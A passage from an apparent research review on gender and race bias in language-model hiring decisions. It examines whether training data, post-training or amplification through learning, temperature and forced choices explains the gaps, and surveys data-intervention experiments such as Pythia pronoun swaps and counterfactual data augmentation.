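The best evidence for overcorrection here is how the gap changes across each company's successive models. OpenAI's models go from favouring men to favouring women to no measurable gap, and Anthropic's gap shrinks from 5.80 points to 0.41. We would expect this pattern if developers first pushed too far and then noticed. But companies also change their pre-training text and the size of their models between versions, and the researchers tested no base models. GPT-3.5-turbo had also been through post-training, so its preference for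 men does not simply reflect the pattern in web text.

The change of direction also depends on the result for GPT-3.5, and other audits of that model conflict with it. In *JobFair*, GPT-3.5 was among the models most biased against men. Gaebler and colleagues, who began with GPT-3.5, also found a moderate advantage for women. The audits used different versions of the model and different tasks, and *JobFair* stated the candidate's gender, whereas the 2026 audit relied on names. Any of these differences might explain the conflict. Until the cause is known, GPT-3.5 is weak evidence that models were once biased against women and later came to favour them.

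### Whether race and gender gaps have a common cause

The researchers also report that the race and gender gaps are positively correlated across models. They consider this consistent with a shared alignment mechanism that shifts a model towards both women and Black candidates. If such a mechanism exists, it would strongly support overcorrection, since developers who train a model against discrimination usually have several groups in mind.

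The correlation depends too much on one or two models to establish a common mechanism. Calculated from the published gaps, it is 0.31 across the 13 models. Leaving out only GPT-3.5-turbo lowers it to −0.07, so there is essentially no relationship among the newer models. Leaving out only Claude 3 Haiku raises it to 0.66, and leaving out both gives 0.24.

The largest gender and race gaps appear in different models. Claude 3 Haiku had the strongest preference for women but no significant race gap, while Llama 3.1 8B had the strongest preference for Black candidates and only a modest one for women. An and colleagues found higher scores for women but lower scores for Black men, whereas a single push in favour of disadvantaged groups would raise both.

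A strong correlation would still not show which stage of training is responsible, since companies also select different web text, which could affect both the race gap and the gender gap. Comparing checkpoints would be a better test. If one stage of post-training changed both gaps in the same model, a common mechanism would be much more plausible.

### Olmo 3 at four checkpoints

In October 2026, Gadhia and colleagues compared checkpoints of the smaller Olmo 3 model, which has 7 billion weights, after pre-training, SFT, DPO and RLVR. They studied only gender, and used stories rather than hiring decisions. Each prompt included a worker's occupation and whether they had been to university, and requested a story of up to 300 words. In half of the 19,200 stories, the prompt specified the worker's gender. In the other half, the model chose it, and a separate language model classified the worker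 as male, female or unclear. This classifier was right 90.5% of the time on stories with a specified gender.

The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after SFT as in the base model, 2.77 times as high after DPO and 3.14 times as high after RLVR. The resulting percentage of women depends on the base model's percentage, so the table applies the three odds ratios to four hypothetical occupations.

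| Women's share in the base model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 13% | 14% |
| 20% | 37% | 41% | 44% |
| 50% | 70% | 73% | 76% |
| 90% | 95% | 96% | 97% |

Most of the change came with SFT. The odds rose further at each later stage, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap a great deal (1.72 to 3.11 for SFT and 2.14 to 4.62 for RLVR). Each interval compares a stage with the base model, not the previous stage, so the study does not establish that DPO or RLVR added anything.

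Post-training raised the odds of a woman threefold but left the occupational stereotypes in place. Across all the checkpoints, those odds were over a thousand times as high for a secretary as for a carpenter. The regression could not have detected a change in the order of the occupations, because it assumes that each stage multiplies the odds equally in every occupation. But the researchers also plot the results for each occupation separately, and carpenters and mechanics remain the least likely to be women.

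### The search for a cause in the SFT data

Gadhia and colleagues then searched the SFT data for the source of the shift. Female words such as "she" and "mother" appeared 2.41 million times and male words 2.24 million times, a difference of 7.7%. Most of the 15 occupations in the study appeared mainly with men. The researchers conclude that neither finding can explain why the odds of a woman more than doubled.

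That rules out the simplest explanation, in which the model copies the overall gender balance of its examples, but the SFT data could still be the cause. The researchers looked for the gender of people in each occupation only in the users' side of the conversations, whereas SFT mainly teaches the model to produce the replies. If users ask about male engineers and the replies invent female ones, this method would miss the female engineers.

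The researchers did not examine an earlier round of training. Ettinger and colleagues started the SFT of the instruction-following model from a version that had already been through SFT for the reasoning model, because this improved the results. The odds ratio of 2.31 therefore covers two rounds of SFT, while the word counts cover only the second.

The shift could also come from examples that do not mention a worker's gender. If a model learns to give considerate answers about equality, that training might also affect how it describes a fictional engineer. Word counts would not detect this generalisation.

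### From stories to hiring decisions

The stories in which the prompt stated the worker's gender are more relevant to hiring than those in which the model chose it, because a CV usually reveals gender too. In the first group, the researchers measured sentiment (how positive the language is) and regard (how favourably the text presents the person).

The base model's stories already showed higher regard for women, by 0.20 standard deviations, but no significant gender difference in sentiment. By the final checkpoint, post-training had lowered sentiment by 1.63 standard deviations in stories about men and 1.23 in stories about women, which left the stories about women more positive. The corresponding change in regard was smaller and not significant by then.

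These results give some support to both sides. The base model's higher regard for women is consistent with web text describing women more warmly, but the gap in sentiment appeared only in post-training. Neither effect was large compared with that of a university degree, which raised regard by 0.54 standard deviations.

When the model chose the worker's gender itself, post-training instead lowered sentiment more for women than for men. The change in women's favour therefore appeared only when the prompt mentioned gender. An explicit mention may trigger what the model learned about treating women fairly. If so, stating a candidate's gender should produce a larger hiring gap than a name does, and Rozado found a slightly larger one.

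Differences between the prompts also complicate the comparison with the base model. The prompts share most of their wording and are much closer than those in the study of OLMo 7B, but the base model had to continue a story that began, for example, "The carpenter is", while the later versions could open with a name. All the versions after SFT received the same prompts, so comparisons between them are cleaner, but the differences between those versions are uncertain.

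The prompt for every version also included an instruction to fill in missing details such as name, gender and ethnicity. An assistant might respond to this by adding diversity, and no employer would ask a model to invent a candidate's gender. Research on hiring choices is therefore more direct evidence, and Wang, Shen and Thaler attribute the demographic effects they found in those choices to alignment.

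Results from Olmo 3's base model also contradict the simplest version of the post-training view, in which a base model has little preference and post-training creates one. The base model's stories made workers female more often than US labour statistics would suggest in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues considered. They chose their final 15 occupations partly on the basis of such results, but that selection cannot explain a pattern found across the full list. In these stories, post-training strengthened an existing lean towards women.

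### Why the two OLMo base models differ

Thaler and colleagues found that the first OLMo base model, OLMo 7B, leaned towards men. Post-training then raised women's share in both OLMo 7B, where it started low, and Olmo 3, where it started higher. The evidence that post-training raises women's share is stronger than the evidence for any claim about where base models start.

The difference between the base models might come from how the researchers measured bias. OLMo 7B could continue its short openings with a generic "he", while Olmo 3 had to invent someone with a name, gender and ethnicity. The two studies also used different occupations and different methods of identifying gender. The same base model could quite possibly look male-leaning in one study and female-leaning in the other.

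The newer training text might also be responsible, in particular the 100 billion tokens of selected material that Olmo 3 was trained on after its main run, in a stage called mid-training. About 58% of this material comes from sources that Ettinger and colleagues label as synthetic, meaning that programs or other AI models produced or rewrote the text. If those models were assistants that already favoured women, the base model could have learned the same bias before its own post-training began.

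Much of the synthetic material is unlikely to have taught the model about gender and jobs. About 29% of the mix is synthetic mathematics and Python code, and another 8% is worked reasoning, largely on technical problems. The more plausible sources are questions and answers (about 14%) and instructions with responses (about 6%). GPT-4o-mini wrote some of the questions from Reddit discussions, and a Qwen model wrote others from Wikipedia. The instruction data includes examples from the supervised fine-tuning set of Tülu 3, an earlier assistant.

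All the synthetic text in mid-training makes up only about 1% of the tokens in Olmo 3's base training, but a small amount of text can still matter when it comes late. When Ettinger and colleagues removed the instructions and worked reasoning from an earlier version of the mid-training mix, the model's average mathematics score fell from 48.7 to 43.1. They measured skills, so the test shows that such text can change a base model's behaviour, but not that it changes how the model writes about women.

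The format of the instruction data makes this explanation somewhat more likely. Ettinger and colleagues replaced the special markers that separate a user's request from the reply with ordinary line breaks, so the base model learned from plain text in which an answer follows a request. When it received a long description of the story to write, it may have responded partly as an assistant would. Ordinary web pages could have had a similar influence, since some in the mix date from late 2024 and 2025, when many people were already publishing text written by chatbots.

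If the bias comes from mid-training, both sides of the dispute could cite that as support. The bias would already be in the base model, as the pre-training view predicts, but it would come from the kind of text developers use in post-training, some of it written by other AI assistants.

Researchers could test this easily, because the Allen Institute has released the checkpoints from before and after mid-training. If the model produced more women in response to the prompts from Gadhia and colleagues only after mid-training, the added material would be the likely cause. If the earlier checkpoint already produced as many, the cause would have to be the web text or the prompt, and giving the same prompt to OLMo 7B would help decide between them.

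## The case that the model's own learning and decisions create the bias

Gadhia and colleagues concluded that the gender balance of Olmo 3's SFT data was too even to explain the model's shift towards women. People who hold the third position would not be surprised, because they think a model exaggerates patterns as it learns, turns slight preferences into firm choices, and can form new stereotypes from its own experience. Mildly skewed data could then lead to a heavily skewed shortlist, and under some conditions even balanced data could.

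### How a 60/40 pattern becomes 100/0

Suppose women are 60% of the cooks in a set of photographs, and a program must predict the gender of a cook whose face is hidden. If it outputs "woman" at random 60% of the time and "man" the rest, it will be right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases. If it always outputs "woman", it will be right in 60%. Training that rewards only correct answers therefore favours always outputting "woman", which turns a 60/40 pattern in the data into 100/0 in the output.

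*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) found a milder form of this in image recognition. Men were the cooks in 33% of the cooking images the model learned from, but in only 16% of its predictions. For serving, men's share fell from 40% to 12%. Across 212 activities, the imbalance grew by five percentage points on average, although fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. The researchers then adjusted the model's answers to keep the gender ratio for each activity close to that in the training images. This cut the amplification by about 40% with almost no loss of accuracy and no new training data, so much of it could be avoided by changing how the model chose its answers.

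The amount of exaggeration depends on how much evidence the program has. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked this out for an idealised classifier that makes as few errors as possible. It chooses between two labels using measurements that follow bell curves. Let *p* be the share of cases that truly have the more common label, and *D* the distance between the two labels' averages in standard deviations. With *L* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / *D*, the classifier picks the more common label in this share of cases:

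1 − (1 − *p*) Φ(*D*/2 − *L*) − *p* Φ(−*D*/2 − *L*),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *z*. The table gives the result when the more common label is correct 60% of the time.

| Distance between the averages (*D*) | How often the classifier picks the 60% label |
|---|---|
| 2 | 62% |
| 1 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 95% |
| 0 (no evidence) | 100% |

In this idealised case, reducing the exaggeration always causes more mistakes. A forced choice between two closely matched CVs resembles the lower rows. If a model has learned that the better candidate is slightly more often the woman, and the CVs give it little other basis for choosing, that pattern will decide most cases. The pattern should matter much less when one candidate is clearly stronger.

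### Why next-word prediction is different

Pre-training rewards a language model for matching the proportions in its training text, so a 60/40 split in the text should stay 60/40 in the model's predictions. Any exaggeration of that split has to come from imperfect learning, later training or the way software picks an answer from those predictions.

Reinforcement learning could have this effect. Suppose an answer earns one point if it is correct and nothing otherwise, and "woman" is correct 60% of the time. A model that answers "woman" with probability *q* earns on average

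0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*,

which is highest at *q* = 1. RLVR could in principle push a model from a mild lean to a fixed answer in this way. But few mathematics or programming problems have a gendered answer.

### When learning exaggerates a pattern

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues built artificial biases into sets of small images to find out when models amplify bias. The model had to sort the images into two classes. The researchers also divided the images into two groups by inverting some of them. In one experiment, they inverted 20% of the images in one class and 80% in the other.

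When inverted images were equally common in both classes, the models showed no amplification. When there was a partial imbalance, the models consistently exaggerated it, most strongly early in training. The researchers think this happened because inversion was easier to recognise than the class, so relying on it was the quickest way to reduce errors. When they swapped the roles of inversion and class, so that the class was easier to recognise, the models at first weakened the imbalance.

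Hiring looks like the situation in which models amplify bias, because a first name usually reveals gender, while it is hard to tell from a CV whether someone would be a good accountant. But Hall and colleagues studied image classifiers with two classes, and they list language modelling among the areas that need further work. They also found that amplification fell once the training set was large enough, but was higher in both the smallest and the largest models than in those between. It is therefore hard to say what their results imply for a language model, since both the model and its training set are very large.

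Leino and colleagues found that bias can arise even when both labels are equally common. In their synthetic data, many weak clues pointed to one label and few to the other. When training examples were scarce, gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights step by step, gave the weak clues too much importance, so the model picked the label they pointed to too often. The effect faded with more examples. This is compatible with Hall and colleagues' result, because their balanced images contained no link between group and class for a model to exaggerate.

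A developer could therefore include equal numbers of successful men and women in the training examples and still leave many small differences in how their CVs are worded. These differences seem unlikely to matter much in pre-training, because it uses so much text. They could more plausibly matter in post-training, where examples about hiring are probably scarce.

According to *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024), the amount of amplification depends on how design choices, such as the number of parameters, interact with properties of the data, such as the imbalance between groups.

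There is little direct evidence from language models. The base version of OLMo 7B was more skewed towards men than its corpus was, but the prompts may explain the difference. Olmo 3 may have reproduced an unmeasured pattern in the supervised fine-tuning replies rather than amplified one.

### How temperature changes a tie-break

Software can also exaggerate a preference after training is over. A language model produces probabilities, and a setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how the software draws an answer from them. If the model's log-odds in favour of the woman are *d* at a temperature of 1, it picks her with probability

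*P*(woman) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*)).

If a model picks the woman from a pair of CVs 56.9% of the time, the average in Rozado's CV experiment, then *d* = ln(0.569 / 0.431), or about 0.28. Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds to about 0.56 and raises her chance of being picked to about 64%.

| Temperature | Chance that the model picks the woman |
|---|---|
| 2 | 53% |
| 1 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 64% |
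| 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 94% |
| 0 (always the likeliest answer) | 100% |

The weights, the prompt and the CVs are the same in every row. An employer who wants consistent results has a good reason to choose a low temperature, but in this example that turns a slight preference into a consistent one. Asking the model three times and taking the majority answer has a similar effect, raising the woman's chance to about 60%.

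This calculation works for a single pair but not for an average over thousands. If a model always picked the woman in 56.9% of pairs and always picked the man in the rest, the average would be the same, but lowering the temperature would change nothing. Real sets of CVs probably fall between these cases.

Experiments on how temperature affects bias have had mixed results, and the three below did not test hiring decisions. In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026), raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the rate of biased code from 0.51 to 0.43 in standard models, as the formula would suggest, but made little difference in reasoning models. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that no single temperature minimised bias across its four models, and that one of them became less biased as the temperature fell. *DIF* (2025), which used multiple-choice questions,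 found no clear pattern.

One reason may be that the formula applies only when the model answers immediately. A model that first writes out its reasoning generates hundreds of words before the verdict, and the temperature affects the choice of each one. Other sampling methods can matter too. Diffusion language models start from a text of blanks and can fill them in different orders, and *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026) reports that the order can affect how the output represents social groups. It compares the output with what the model learned instead of with the training data, which isolates the effect of sampling.

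### What happens when the model can declare a tie

If the format creates much of the gap, allowing ties should remove it. Chen and Xiao tested this in *Beyond the Name* (2026) for ethnicity, not gender, with nine open models that always gave their most likely answer. The CVs were identical except for a closing section on activities and interests, which hinted at the candidate's background. Each model compared a CV with this section to the same CV without it.

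When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so in at least 94% of pairs. When they had to choose, they overwhelmingly picked the first CV, a stronger version of the order effect that Rozado found. The forced choices produced a selection ratio of 0.39 relative to Anglo candidates, which would normally suggest severe discrimination, but this disparity disappeared when ties were allowed. When the models scored CVs separately, any effect of ethnicity common to the minority groups was below 0.13 points out of 100. Rozado's single ratings likewise showed almost no gender gap.

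Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious, and it probably is as a measure of how the models rate the candidates. But if an employer's software forces a choice, the candidates who lose are still rejected, even if the model would have rated them equally when allowed to give a tie.

A model can also invent a reason for its choice. *Acmite* (2026), which presents a method for reducing gender bias, gives an example in which a model continues a story about a man and a woman with identical interview scores and no relevant difference between them. The unmodified model added a final interview in which the woman showed "exceptional creativity" and the man "strong analytical skills", then had the committee hire the woman for her innovative approach. This suggests that a reasonable-sounding explanation is poor evidence that a model had a real reason for its choice, though a single example doesn't show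 how often models invent reasons.

### A hiring game with invented groups

The mechanisms so far mostly exaggerate an existing pattern. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues from Princeton University and the University of Chicago tested whether models can form stereotypes with no pattern to start from. They adapted a game that psychologists had used with people.

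Each model played a hiring consultant in a fictional city whose residents came from four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, it was given a job opening and one applicant from each group, chose one, and was told whether the hire had succeeded. Each success earned one point. The 20 jobs fell into four types according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them, with doctors high on both and janitors low on both. Every applicant had the same 90% chance of success in every job, but the models were not told this.

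The main measure, the stratification index, shows how far the player confined each group to particular types of job. For each group *g*, let *p*(*j*) be the share of its hires that went to job type *j*. The entropy of these shares,

*H*(*g*) = −Σ *p*(*j*) log₂ *p*(*j*),

is 2 when a group's hires are spread evenly over the four types and 0 when they are all of one type. The index is 2 minus the average entropy of the four groups. It is therefore 0 for an even spread, 1 if each group is split evenly between two types of job, and 2 if each group is confined to one.

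| Player | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning before answering | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Within each family, the newer and larger models segregated the groups more, though all these models are now old. When answering directly, Claude Sonnet 4 had an index more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku. Models that did better on BBQ, a standard test of social bias in question answering, tended to do worse in the game.

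Wu and colleagues attribute the result to a lack of exploration. If a Tufa succeeds as a doctor, the model hires another Tufa the next time it needs a doctor, so it gets no evidence that a Reku would have done just as well. At a success rate of 90%, the first choice usually works, so a random early decision becomes a fixed pattern. This doesn't lower the player's expected score, which is 36 out of 40 for every strategy.

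The researchers checked whether the models already associated the invented names with certain jobs. The jobs each group ended up in varied greatly between runs, about as much as when people made the assignments. The researchers also gave the models single vacancies with no history and combined 400 of these choices, which produced indices between 0.03 and 0.23. With 400 random choices spread over the groups, the index should be about 0.02. The researchers instead use 0.25 as the figure for random assignment, which comes from games of only 40 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 0.23 when answering directly, may therefore have had some initial associations, and its assignments were also the most similar from run to run. The evidence that the stereotypes formed during the game is stronger for most of the other models.

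The same thing happened when models assigned refugees to cities (an average index of 1.13) and conscripts to military branches (1.26). *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025) reports that teams of AI agents with no predefined biases developed stereotypes about one another. The effect was stronger after more rounds of interaction and when some agents had authority over others.

### Remedies tested in the game

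Raising the temperature to 1.5 made no significant difference in three of the four models tested, and the fourth still segregated the groups more than people did. Asking the models to reason before answering helped only slightly. Telling them to be fair, or describing the city as one that values diversity, helped in some cases but much less than changing the goal did.

The most effective remedy was a bonus for variety. The first hire from a group in a given type of job earned an extra point, the second earned half a point, the third earned a third of a point, and so on. Almost every model except Gemini then spread the groups more evenly than random assignment would. But when the researchers made each group truly better at one type of job, the bonus lowered the number of successful hires.

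Relevant information about the applicants also helped. In the refugee version, giving each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, compared with 0.42 for hair colour and tattoo shape. A real CV contains far more relevant information, so the index would probably be lower in ordinary screening.

Wu and colleagues also ran a version in which the success rates differed, ranging from 75% to 90%. Afterwards the models named the best group for a job only 26% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because even a player who tried every group equally in 40 rounds would see only two or three results for each group in each type of job, far too few to tell 90% from 85%.

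### How much of the gender gap this could explain

The hiring game did not test gender, and its results may not apply to groups that appear in the models' training data. When Wu and colleagues replaced the invented groups with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and used jobs that people stereotypically associate with each, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still segregated them strongly. But the assignments varied much less from run to run, which suggests that the models were mostly relying on associations from training. The same would probably happen with gender, since the training data contains far more about men and women than about an invented group like the Tufa.

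Most screening also gives the model no feedback. An employer may need months to find out whether a new hire performs well, and a model that reads each CV in a separate session has no earlier decisions to learn from. Rozado used fresh sessions when he swapped the names, so stereotypes learned from earlier hiring decisions can't explain the preference for women he found. Such stereotypes could become a problem for agents that remember past hires and their outcomes.

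Amplification and tie-breaking are more relevant to the audits, but they explain the size of a gap better than its direction. A model that exaggerated the gender balance of mentions in web text would favour men, which most models in recent audits did not. A model that broke ties purely by order would have favoured neither gender in Rozado's experiment. A shared format also cannot explain why Ministral and Gemma leaned in opposite directions.

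The habits may also come from training. If newer models settle on a pattern faster than older ones, the tendency is not fixed across all language models, and developers may have strengthened it by rewarding models for generalising from a few examples. Wu and colleagues point out that this ability also lets models learn new tasks quickly. Such a habit would come from training data in a broad sense, but balancing the men and women in that data would not remove it.

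In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) describe another case that is hard to attribute to either the data or the model. They argue that a model can imitate biased behaviour it has read about, even when the text correctly describes the behaviour as biased. In their experiments on economic decisions, GPT-4o and Qwen followed other people's reported behaviour even when it clearly revealed nothing about their preferences. If this extends to hiring, a model could learn to prefer one gender partly from research papers that document discrimination. The mistake would lie in what the model learned, since the papers would be accurate and would condemn the discrimination.

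## Whether changing the training data changes the bias

If the training data causes gender bias, changing the data and keeping everything else the same should change the bias. Most of the evidence so far does not test this. Thaler and colleagues compared OLMo 7B with its corpus, and Gadhia and colleagues compared Olmo 3 at different stages of training, but neither team changed the training data. Other researchers have changed pre-training text, fine-tuning examples and preference data, but no published study appears to have then measured whether the model prefers male or female job candidates.

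### What an ideal experiment would look like

The labour market may have influenced both the corpus and the post-training data, so a correlation cannot show which one caused an assistant's stereotypes. An experiment can separate the two by changing only the pronouns in the corpus. If the assistant then behaves differently, the corpus must be the cause.

Ideally, researchers would train two copies of the same checkpoint, one on the original text and the other on text altered in a single respect, in the same order and with the same settings. Both copies would then go through the same post-training and assess the same CVs. The researchers would repeat the whole procedure several times to account for variation between runs. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) found that even exact reruns of the same stretch of training gave different results, which they attribute to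 noise from spreading the work over many processors.

Researchers could alter the post-training data in the same way. Let *G*(*p*, *s*) be the gender gap of a model with pre-training text *p* and post-training data *s*, where 0 marks the original data and 1 the altered data. Then

effect of the pre-training text = *G*(*p*₀, *s*₀) − *G*(*p*₁, *s*₀),

effect of the post-training data = *G*(*p*₀, *s*₀) − *G*(*p*₀, *s*₁).

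If altering the corpus reduced an 8-point gap to 6 points, and altering the post-training data reduced it to 1, most of the gap would depend on the post-training data. If either change alone removed the whole gap, the gap would depend on both the original corpus and the original post-training data, and neither could be singled out as the cause.

Nadkarni and colleagues point out that a feature of the training data can contribute to a model's bias without being its only cause. If changing the data doesn't change the bias, the result is hard to interpret, since the researchers may have altered the wrong feature. If removing a bias from real data reduces the model's bias, the real data contributed to that bias. Adding an artificial bias can show only that data of that kind could increase the model's bias.

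### The Pythia experiment

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this experiment. Pythia is a family of 16 base models trained on the same public text in the same order. They resumed training from a checkpoint near the end, after replacing the masculine pronouns in the remaining text with feminine ones. They altered the last 21 billion tokens, or 7% of the training, for models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion weights. For the 1.4-billion model only, they also tried altering the last 21%.

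They then gave the models two tests of gender stereotypes. WinoBias uses sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, like those of Kotek and colleagues, and the researchers counted how often a model chose the more stereotypical pronoun. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a less stereotyped version. Bias fell on both tests at every model size. The effect was greatest in the larger models, and on WinoBias the largest model went from choosing the stereotypical pronoun more often to choosing the opposite one more often. The models' general ability to predict text hardly changed.

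This is strong evidence that pronouns in pre-training text affect a base model's gender associations. It also shows that text added late in training can have a large effect, even after the model has learned from far more unaltered text. That makes it somewhat more plausible that the synthetic text added late in Olmo 3's base training influenced how the model writes about women.

The experiment, however, made nearly all the pronouns feminine instead of balancing them. If a model responds by preferring "she" for every job, it will pick the stereotypical pronoun half the time on a test with equal numbers of male-typed and female-typed jobs, which looks like an absence of stereotypes. In the terms used for the hiring audits, the level has changed but the slope may not have. This cannot fully explain the largest model's result, because always preferring "she" would not bring the score below 50%.

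Biderman and colleagues tested only base models, so it is unknown whether the change would have lasted through post-training. They changed pronouns but not names, and they did not test CVs or hiring decisions. They also leave open whether the CrowS-Pairs scores fluctuated erratically during training because the bias itself changed or because the test is unreliable.

### Changing the pronouns around particular jobs

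Nadkarni and colleagues changed the training data more selectively, early in the pre-training of two OLMo 2 models. They first found WinoBias questions that a model answered correctly when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and wrongly when it did not, then looked for training documents that mentioned the jobs in those questions. They changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones in the documents about male-typed jobs and, in separate runs, feminine pronouns to masculine ones in those about female-typed jobs. They ran each version three times.

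Bias fell in both models and for both kinds of job. Adding "he" to documents about female-typed jobs worked as well as adding "she" to documents about male-typed jobs, so the benefit did not depend on making text more feminine. This supports the idea that models learn the slope from text that mentions a job and a gender together.

The smaller OLMo 2 model changed more than the larger one, whereas in Pythia the larger models changed more. But the smaller OLMo 2 model also started out more biased and trained on altered text for 500 steps, compared with 150 for the larger one, so the two experiments together don't show how model size matters. In both, the researchers tested the models right after training on the altered text. Further training on ordinary text might have restored some of the bias.

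Some bias also remained, possibly because the models learned to associate some jobs with men from text that never puts a pronoun near a job title. The same researchers' experiments on factual knowledge suggest this explanation. When they replaced every document that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", the models learned fewer of the facts, but their accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points above that of a simple guessing strategy. Learning stopped completely only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either half.

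### Counterfactual data augmentation

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) aims to balance the training data by adding gender-swapped copies of sentences. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) gave an early formal definition. The developer starts with a list of word pairs such as "he" and "she" or "father" and "mother". *On Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Biases in Multilingual Settings* (2023) used 193 pairs. A program finds the sentences that contain these words and replaces each word with its partner. In an example from *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025), "the guy programmed at his computer" becomes "the woman programmed at her computer". The developer then trains the model further on the originals and the copies together.

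*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) describes two other versions. In one, the developer uses only the swapped copies. In the other, the developer swaps some sentences at random and keeps only one form of each. The two methods have quite different effects on women's share of an occupation's gendered mentions in the new training text.

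| Method | Women's share afterwards | If the share was 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Originals and swapped copies | 50% | 50% |
| Swapped copies only | 1 − *p* | 80% |
| Each sentence swapped with probability ½ | 50% on average | About 50% |
| All masculine words made feminine, similar to Pythia | 100% | 100% |

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) keeps each original sentence and adds a copy with the gender swapped, so every description, favourable or not, appears equally often with each gender. If the corpus has a sentence praising a female engineer, CDA adds the same sentence about a male one. It could therefore reduce a preference for women that came from more favourable descriptions of them, whereas equalising only the number of male and female engineers would not.

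In theory, swapping every relevant word in the training data should remove any bias that the same swaps can reveal. But developers usually apply counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) to a model that has already learned from a huge unaltered corpus, and the extra training only partly changes what it learned.

According to Parihar and colleagues, counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) reduces measured bias but often makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. They blame both crude swaps that ignore context and sentences that differ too much from what the model learned in pre-training. For example, a sentence about a woman's maternity leave makes little sense after a swap that changes only the pronoun.

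Their own method uses a larger model, Llama 3 8B, to rewrite each swapped sentence with more context. It then discards the sentences for which the smaller model's uncertainty about meaning is highest, for example the top 30%. On five small models, including BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, this reduced bias more than ordinary CDA and preserved the models' language ability. This is a promising remedy but a less clean experiment, because the larger model's rewriting changes more than gender and may add a gender bias of its own.

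Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, found that swapping words from a list can also produce ungrammatical sentences and does not generalise to words outside the list. Even in English, "her" can correspond to "him" or "his", and in Hindi other words in the sentence may also have to change. For CV screening, the gaps in the list are probably the more serious problem, because a model could learn to treat "he" and "she" alike and still react to the name of a women's college.

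### When balancing the examples did not work

Pronoun tests are a long way from judging a person's career. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, used a task that is somewhat closer to screening. They took RoBERTa, an older model that classifies text, and fine-tuned it to identify people's occupations from online biographies. The dataset had more than 400,000 biographies in 28 occupations, with the pronouns removed. For each occupation, they calculated

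bias ratio = (share of women's biographies classified correctly) / (share of men's biographies classified correctly).

A ratio below 1 means that the model recognises women in that occupation less often than men. Male surgeons, for example, were 1.3 times as likely as female surgeons to be correctly identified, which gives a ratio of about 0.77. An employer who used such a model to find surgeons would miss a larger share of the women than of the men.

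The researchers first changed the pre-trained model, either by adding random noise to its representations of words or by mathematically removing a gender component from them. These changes greatly altered the model's gender associations before fine-tuning but hardly affected the bias ratios afterwards. Even a model with no pre-training had a very similar pattern of bias across occupations (a correlation of 0.93 with the ordinary model), so the biographies alone were evidently enough to produce the bias.

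In a regression, the bias ratio was 6.5% higher when women's share of an occupation's biographies was 10% higher, while the associations from pre-training made very little difference. But when Steed and colleagues used equal numbers of men's and women's biographies for each occupation, the pattern of bias hardly changed (its correlation with the original was 0.94).

Women's share of the biographies predicted the bias, but equalising the numbers of women's and men's biographies did not remove it, which illustrates why experiments are better evidence than correlations. The researchers explain that the share is only a rough indicator of what the model learns. Removing some of the men's biographies does not change how the rest describe men and women.

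Pre-training still had some influence. In another task, detecting toxic comments, the researchers deleted every mention of terms such as "gay" from the fine-tuning data, but this changed the pattern of bias only in a model without pre-training. A pre-trained model had apparently already learned from the web that such words often appear in insults. Steed and colleagues also cite *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) as evidence that an extra round of bias-reduction training before fine-tuning can help in later tasks.

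These results apply best to an employer who trains a model on its own records, as Amazon did. Most employers who use a general assistant only write a prompt. *Bias after Prompting* (2025), by researchers at Apple, reports that on a pronoun task, a model's gender bias before and after prompting had correlations of at least 0.94. Without hundreds of thousands of new examples to learn from, a model seems to keep most of its existing associations.

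### Swapping the instruction data between models

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) came closest to the ideal of varying both stages. It studied cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number, rather than gender bias, but its cross-tuning method could be applied to gender just as well.

One study fine-tuned two pre-trained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. It used three random seeds per combination, which gave 12 models, and scored each model from −1 to 1 on each of 32 cognitive biases. If instruction data determined these biases, models fine-tuned on the same dataset should have had similar scores, whereas if pre-training did, the similarity should have been between models that started from the same pre-trained model.

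| Average distance between models' bias scores | Within a group | Between groups |
|---|---|---|
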